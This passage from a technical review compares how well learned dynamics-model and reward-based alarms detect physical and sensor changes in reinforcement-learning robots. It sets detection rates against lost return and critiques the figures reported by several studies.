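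Nasvytis and colleagues tested the PEDM+C alarm on Reacher in 2024. It missed four of the five severe changes in nearly every episode and detected the fifth, action noise, reasonably often.

If both studies used the same severe settings, as their closely matching AUROCs suggest, these changes lower Reacher's return by 12% on average. If the four changes that PEDM+C missed were harmless, action noise alone would have to lower the return by about 60%. That seems unlikely, because Haider and colleagues chose the settings for their visible effect on the policy. On Reacher, altered dynamics therefore probably lower the return without triggering the alarm, even though the scores separate most of the changes well. A severe change in mass is even harder to detect, because it barely affects even PEDM's scores.

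The claim that small changes are harmless is also partly a matter of definition. Haider and colleagues call a disturbance minor if the policy should perform as if nothing had changed, and severe if its performance should suffer. They set aside "hidden cases", in which the dynamics change greatly but the return stays the same, and study only disturbances whose size corresponds to their effect on return. This is reasonable for a first test, but it excludes many of the changes that could be easy to detect yet harmless, or harmful yet hard to detect.

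The averages can also hide larger losses. A mean loss of 1% over five types of change could come from a 5% loss for one type and none for the others. The change also begins at a random step, so about half of a typical episode comes before it. A 15% loss over whole HalfCheetah episodes therefore means the robot lost about 30% of its reward after the change began, and a permanent fault would keep reducing reward at that higher rate.

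Haider and colleagues reran the 2021 sensor faults, so readers can compare detection with loss of return in several environments. The table covers slow sensor drift, which is an observation fault.

| Environment | Return without fault | Return with drift | Loss | PEDM's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −81 | −80 | none | 1.00 |
| CartPole | 500 | 468 | 6% | 0.57 |
| LunarLander | 222 | 193 | 13% | 0.74 |
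| Ant | 3,293 | 3,173 | 4% | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,824 | 2,807 | 1% | 0.65 |
| Hopper | 2,658 | 2,599 | 2% | 0.77 |
| Walker2D | 2,238 | 2,217 | 1% | 0.63 |

Across tasks, AUROC is a poor predictor of how much a change lowers return. PEDM detects the drift best in the task where the drift does not lower return, and worst in the task where it lowers return by 6%. Within one task, a larger fault is usually both easier to detect and more harmful, as in the Reacher sweep.

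### A few percent more gravity

In the 2021 benchmark, some small physical changes, such as raising gravity by at most 7% in the PyBullet robots, cause far larger losses. The table shows the returns that Danesh and Fern report. The last column is an estimate of the share of normal reward that the agent still earned after onset, assuming that reward normally arrives at a steady rate and that onset is equally likely at any step.

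| Environment | Normal return | Return with altered gravity | Loss | Reward kept after onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 405 | 19% | 62% |
| Ant | 3,297 | 1,955 | 41% | 19% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,821 | 2,037 | 28% | 44% |
| Hopper | 2,678 | 1,474 | 45% | 10% |
| Walker2D | 2,241 | 1,513 | 32% | 35% |

If these numbers are right, the rule that small changes do little harm fails badly. But the results do not show that the gravity change went unseen, because RIQN's AUROC of 0.84 on Hopper is an average over four dynamics changes. Its AUROC for gravity would be 0.34 if it had separated the other three perfectly, and higher if it had done worse on them. The average therefore tells us very little about how well RIQN detected the gravity change.

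The timing of alarms is more worrying. If Hopper's runs last 1,000 steps, about 500 remain after an average onset, and 10% of the reward from those steps equals 50 steps of normal hopping. With false alarms limited to one per 10,000 steps, RIQN would need roughly 130 steps to raise an alarm, and by then the average Hopper would have lost nearly all of that remaining reward. This comparison combines several rough estimates, so it shows only that a detector with a tolerable false-alarm rate could easily raise the alarm too late.

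There are also reasons to doubt the returns. Danesh and Fern write that they avoided changes that make a policy fail completely soon after onset, which is hard to reconcile with a Hopper that keeps only a tenth of its reward. The losses also vary little between very different changes. CartPole's mean return is between 405 and 412 for wind from either side, altered gravity, and a pole that can grow to four times its normal length. Chobanov, by contrast, suggested that gravity hardly affected a CartPole agent, even at three times its normal strength. One possible explanation is that switching to the altered simulator itself disturbed the agent, but this is conjecture.

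Haider and colleagues' rerun adds to the doubt, because slow sensor drift lowered the four PyBullet robots' return by only 1% to 4%, compared with 24% to 34% in 2021. Some other faults lowered return more in the rerun than in 2021, so the 2021 losses are not uniformly too high. Someone would need to repeat the gravity test with a control in which the simulator switches at onset but gravity stays the same.

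### Return against friction and mass

Research on robust policies better measures how much changes in friction and mass can lower return. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Vinitsky, Du and colleagues tested PPO policies on MuJoCo robots with altered torso mass and ground friction. For Hopper, they multiplied each by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. For HalfCheetah and Ant, the mass factor ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and the friction factor from 0.1 to 0.9. In a second test, they applied only the highest or lowest friction factor, and only to some parts of the body. They trained the comparison policy on random mass and friction values from the same ranges.

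| Mean return | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and friction altered, ordinary policy | 1,182 | 5,659 | 6,336 |
| Mass and friction altered, policy trained on the ranges | 2,662 | 3,864 | 6,743 |
| Friction altered on some parts, ordinary policy | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| Friction altered on some parts, policy trained on the ranges | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

When friction changes by 30% on some body parts, the ordinary Hopper policy earns less than a third of the return that the other policy earns on the same altered robots. The other policy's much better performance shows that the altered task is still possible, and that most of the gap comes from the ordinary policy's lack of robustness. The table does not show how much of its normal return the ordinary policy lost, but the gap is large enough that friction changes may well lower return.

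HalfCheetah's ordinary policy still earns a return of over 5,500 with much larger changes. One likely reason is that its episodes never end early, so a stumble only slows it down. Hopper's episode ends when it falls, so it loses all later reward. The same percentage change in friction can therefore lower one robot's return much more than another's.

More recent work shows the same general pattern. Herremans and colleagues altered torso mass and friction on Hopper, and joint damping and gear ratio on Reacher, both in MuJoCo. Each change reduced the return of their ordinary model-based policy, and planning against harmful state shifts made the reduction smaller without retraining. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a heavy enough cart pushed most tested methods towards failure on InvertedPendulum, a MuJoCo task much like CartPole. The loss of only 2% on CartPole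 in 2023 therefore does not mean that balancing policies can handle any amount of extra mass.

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 robust learning methods across 273 settings that disturb observations, actions, dynamics, rewards or timing. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both got markedly worse as the disturbances grew. Methods designed for one kind of disturbance were not reliably the best at handling it. The size of change that starts to lower return therefore depends on the policy as well as the physics, so an operator who replaces the policy has to measure it again.

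There is good evidence that changes in friction lower return, but almost none on whether learned dynamics models detect them. The studies that introduced RIQN, PEDM, DEXTER and ACTI do not test altered friction. A single slip may topple a Hopper, in which case an alarm that needs many slips would come too late.

The Reacher force sweep seems to be the only published one that plots detection and return together as the change in dynamics grows. The 2026 severity sweep on LunarLander measured PEDM's AUROC at five sizes of change, but not the return at each. Herremans and colleagues came close to measuring both for friction and mass. Their agent contains an ensemble of dynamics models and uses the largest difference between any two members' predictions to cut a plan short when the models become unreliable. On Reacher, planning without this cut did worse than the original policy. Recording the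 one-step error in the same altered episodes would have shown how large a change in friction or mass must be for detection, and how much that change lowers return.

### Slow sensor drift and a robot that falls first

Hong measured alarms and falls in the same episodes, but altered the readings rather than the physics. For HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, Hong trained a PPO policy and a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The score is the squared distance between the prediction and the next observation. Starting at step 300 of a 1,000-step episode, Hong added an offset in a fixed direction to the velocity readings. In the linear version, the offset after $t$ steps is $\varepsilon t$, so $\varepsilon$ is the drift rate.

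Three kinds of alarm rule monitor the score. The first compares a moving average of the score with its level before the drift and requires a run of high values to raise an alarm. The second uses the variance of recent scores, and the third uses a high percentile of the clean scores. With each rule, the share of episodes with an alarm rose from near zero to near one over a narrow range of drift rates. Hong calls the midpoint the threshold, $\varepsilon^*$. The table gives the range of $\varepsilon^*$ across settings of the moving-average rule and the offset that a drift at that rate would reach after 700 steps.

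| Robot | Squared error without drift | Threshold rate $\varepsilon^*$ | Offset after 700 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003 to 0.004 | 0.21 to 2.8 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.21 to 2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.07 to 0.7 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007 to 0.012 | 4.9 to 8.4, if it stayed up |

Whether a drift triggers an alarm depends on the length of the episode as well as the drift rate. If an alarm needs an offset of 0.7, a drift of 0.001 per step reaches it after 700 steps, at the end of the episode, while a drift of 0.0001 would need 7,000 steps. In a robot that runs all day, a drift below the published threshold could still trigger an alarm eventually.

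The threshold also depends on the alarm rule. Hong's fitted formula implies that doubling the required score level multiplies $\varepsilon^*$ by about 1.35 on HalfCheetah and by 2.5 on Ant. The low $\varepsilon^*$ values for Walker2d are not very reliable, because its detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes even at the slowest drift.

Hopper has the smallest prediction error and the highest threshold. At a drift of 0.05 per step, the robot fell 25 steps after onset on average, and no detector raised an alarm. Hong calls this "collapse before awareness" and measures it with the gap

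$$\Delta = T_{\text{collapse}} - T_{\text{detection}},$$

which is negative when the fall comes first. This is a better measure of a useful alarm than delay alone. The same gap for changes in mass or friction would answer the question of harm directly in robots that can fall.

The drift caused most of Hopper's early falls, which came after only 25 steps. Hopper's policy was already unstable, and about half its episodes ended in a fall even with almost no drift. But if half the robots fall at a constant rate over 700 steps, only about 2% would fall in any 25-step period. A more stable policy might still have lasted long enough for an alarm.

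Hong calls the failure fundamentally unmonitorable, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. The detector needed about 50 steps of data after onset, so it could not have warned of a fall at step 25. A faster rule might, since PEDM+C detected severe dynamics changes on CartPole within three steps. Hong also rejects CUSUM because its false-positive rate exceeded 95% without any drift. Basing the threshold on the highest totals in clean episodes would reduce those false alarms but make the alarm slower.

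### Why periodic drift escapes

In another test, the offset follows a sine wave, $\varepsilon\sin(2\pi\cdot 0.01\,t)$, which repeats every 100 steps. Hong reports that no detector reacted on any robot, even at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and explains that positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle, so the prediction error contains no information about the drift.

The claim that errors cancel over a cycle cannot be correct for a squared error. Errors of +0.3 and −0.3 sum to zero, but each contributes 0.09 after squaring. The percentile rule doesn't average over a cycle, so errors can't cancel there either.

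A better explanation is that a slow offset enters both sides of the comparison. Suppose the offset is $\delta_t$ and the network's prediction changes by $J\delta_t$ when its input changes by $\delta_t$. The offset then adds approximately

$$J\delta_t - \delta_{t+1}$$

to the prediction error. If the network mostly carries each velocity over to the next step, $J$ is close to 1 and the two terms nearly cancel. With $J = 0.9$ and a sine wave of height 0.5, about 0.06 remains at the peak of the error, which adds about 0.004 to the squared error on average over the peak's neighbourhood. HalfCheetah's average squared error without drift is 0.163, so such an addition would be hard to notice. In reality, $J$ varies with posture and ground contact, and this figure is only an illustration.

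The comparison between the two kinds of drift is also uneven, because the same $\varepsilon$ produces very different offsets.

| Steps after onset | Linear offset, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Sine offset, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 75 | 0.75 | −0.01 |
| 625 | 6.25 | 0.01 |

At this setting, Hong found that linear drift multiplied the power of HalfCheetah's error signal by about 200, while the sine wave left it near its clean level. The drift's offset was hundreds of times larger than the sine wave's, which explains the difference without assuming that periodic signals have any special property.

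The difference in size does not fully explain the results, since a sine wave of height 0.5 exceeds the smallest linear offset that triggered alarms on HalfCheetah. The alarm rates on Walker2d also conflict. Its detectors raised alarms in at least 12% of episodes with the slowest linear drift, which Hong treats as false alarms, but almost never with a sine wave. Comparing the two results would require applying the same false-alarm correction to both. A slow periodic drift may well be hard to detect, but Hong's results do not show that it is undetectable.

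### Alarms on the reward

A detector could also monitor the reward directly, and would then not flag changes that don't reduce the policy's reward. How quickly it detects other changes depends on how often the reward arrives and how much it normally varies.

Suppose a HalfCheetah earns an average of 3 points per step, with independent Gaussian variation of standard deviation 1. Its normal return over 1,000 steps is 3,000. The results below use the corrected delay approximation for CUSUM, with a separate test designed for each loss and a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 steps.

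| Drop in reward per step | Mean delay (steps) | Reward lost before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,560 | 77 |
| 3% | 700 | 63 |
| 10% | 114 | 34 |
| 30% | 18 | 16 |

The alarm is slow when the loss is small, but the robot also loses little return before it sounds. Even in the first row, the robot loses less than 3% of a normal episode's return before the alarm, spread over more than two episodes. Real rewards rise and fall with each stride, so successive values are correlated and real delays would probably be longer.

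Detecting a change by monitoring whole returns is slower still, and took hundreds of episodes in Canonaco and colleagues' tests. An alarm that checks the reward at every step avoids most of this delay if the task provides a useful reward that often.

In CartPole, the reward stays constant until the pole falls, so it can't be used to detect a change before then. Hopper is similar because it can earn a normal reward on most of the steps before a fall. A dynamics model can detect the altered motion before the fall.

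The reward may also vary for reasons unrelated to a fault. Reacher's reward depends on the distance to a target that moves between episodes, so a distant target can look like poor performance. A robot outside a simulator also has to measure its own reward. If HalfCheetah's reward were calculated from a speed reading 1 unit too high, the error would add 1 point per step and could hide a real loss of speed. Simulated studies can avoid this problem by calculating the reward from the true state.

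A detector could combine the two approaches by weighting each prediction error by its expected effect on future return, $\nabla V(s)\cdot\delta$. Herremans and colleagues already calculate this gradient for planning. In principle, a small error that tips the pole would then get more weight than a large error in the cart's position, and the detector could raise an alarm before the reward fell. But the value network learned $V$ in the unaltered environment, so its gradient may be wrong once a fault changes which movements are safe. For example, a heavier robot may need more room to recover from the same tilt than the original robot did.
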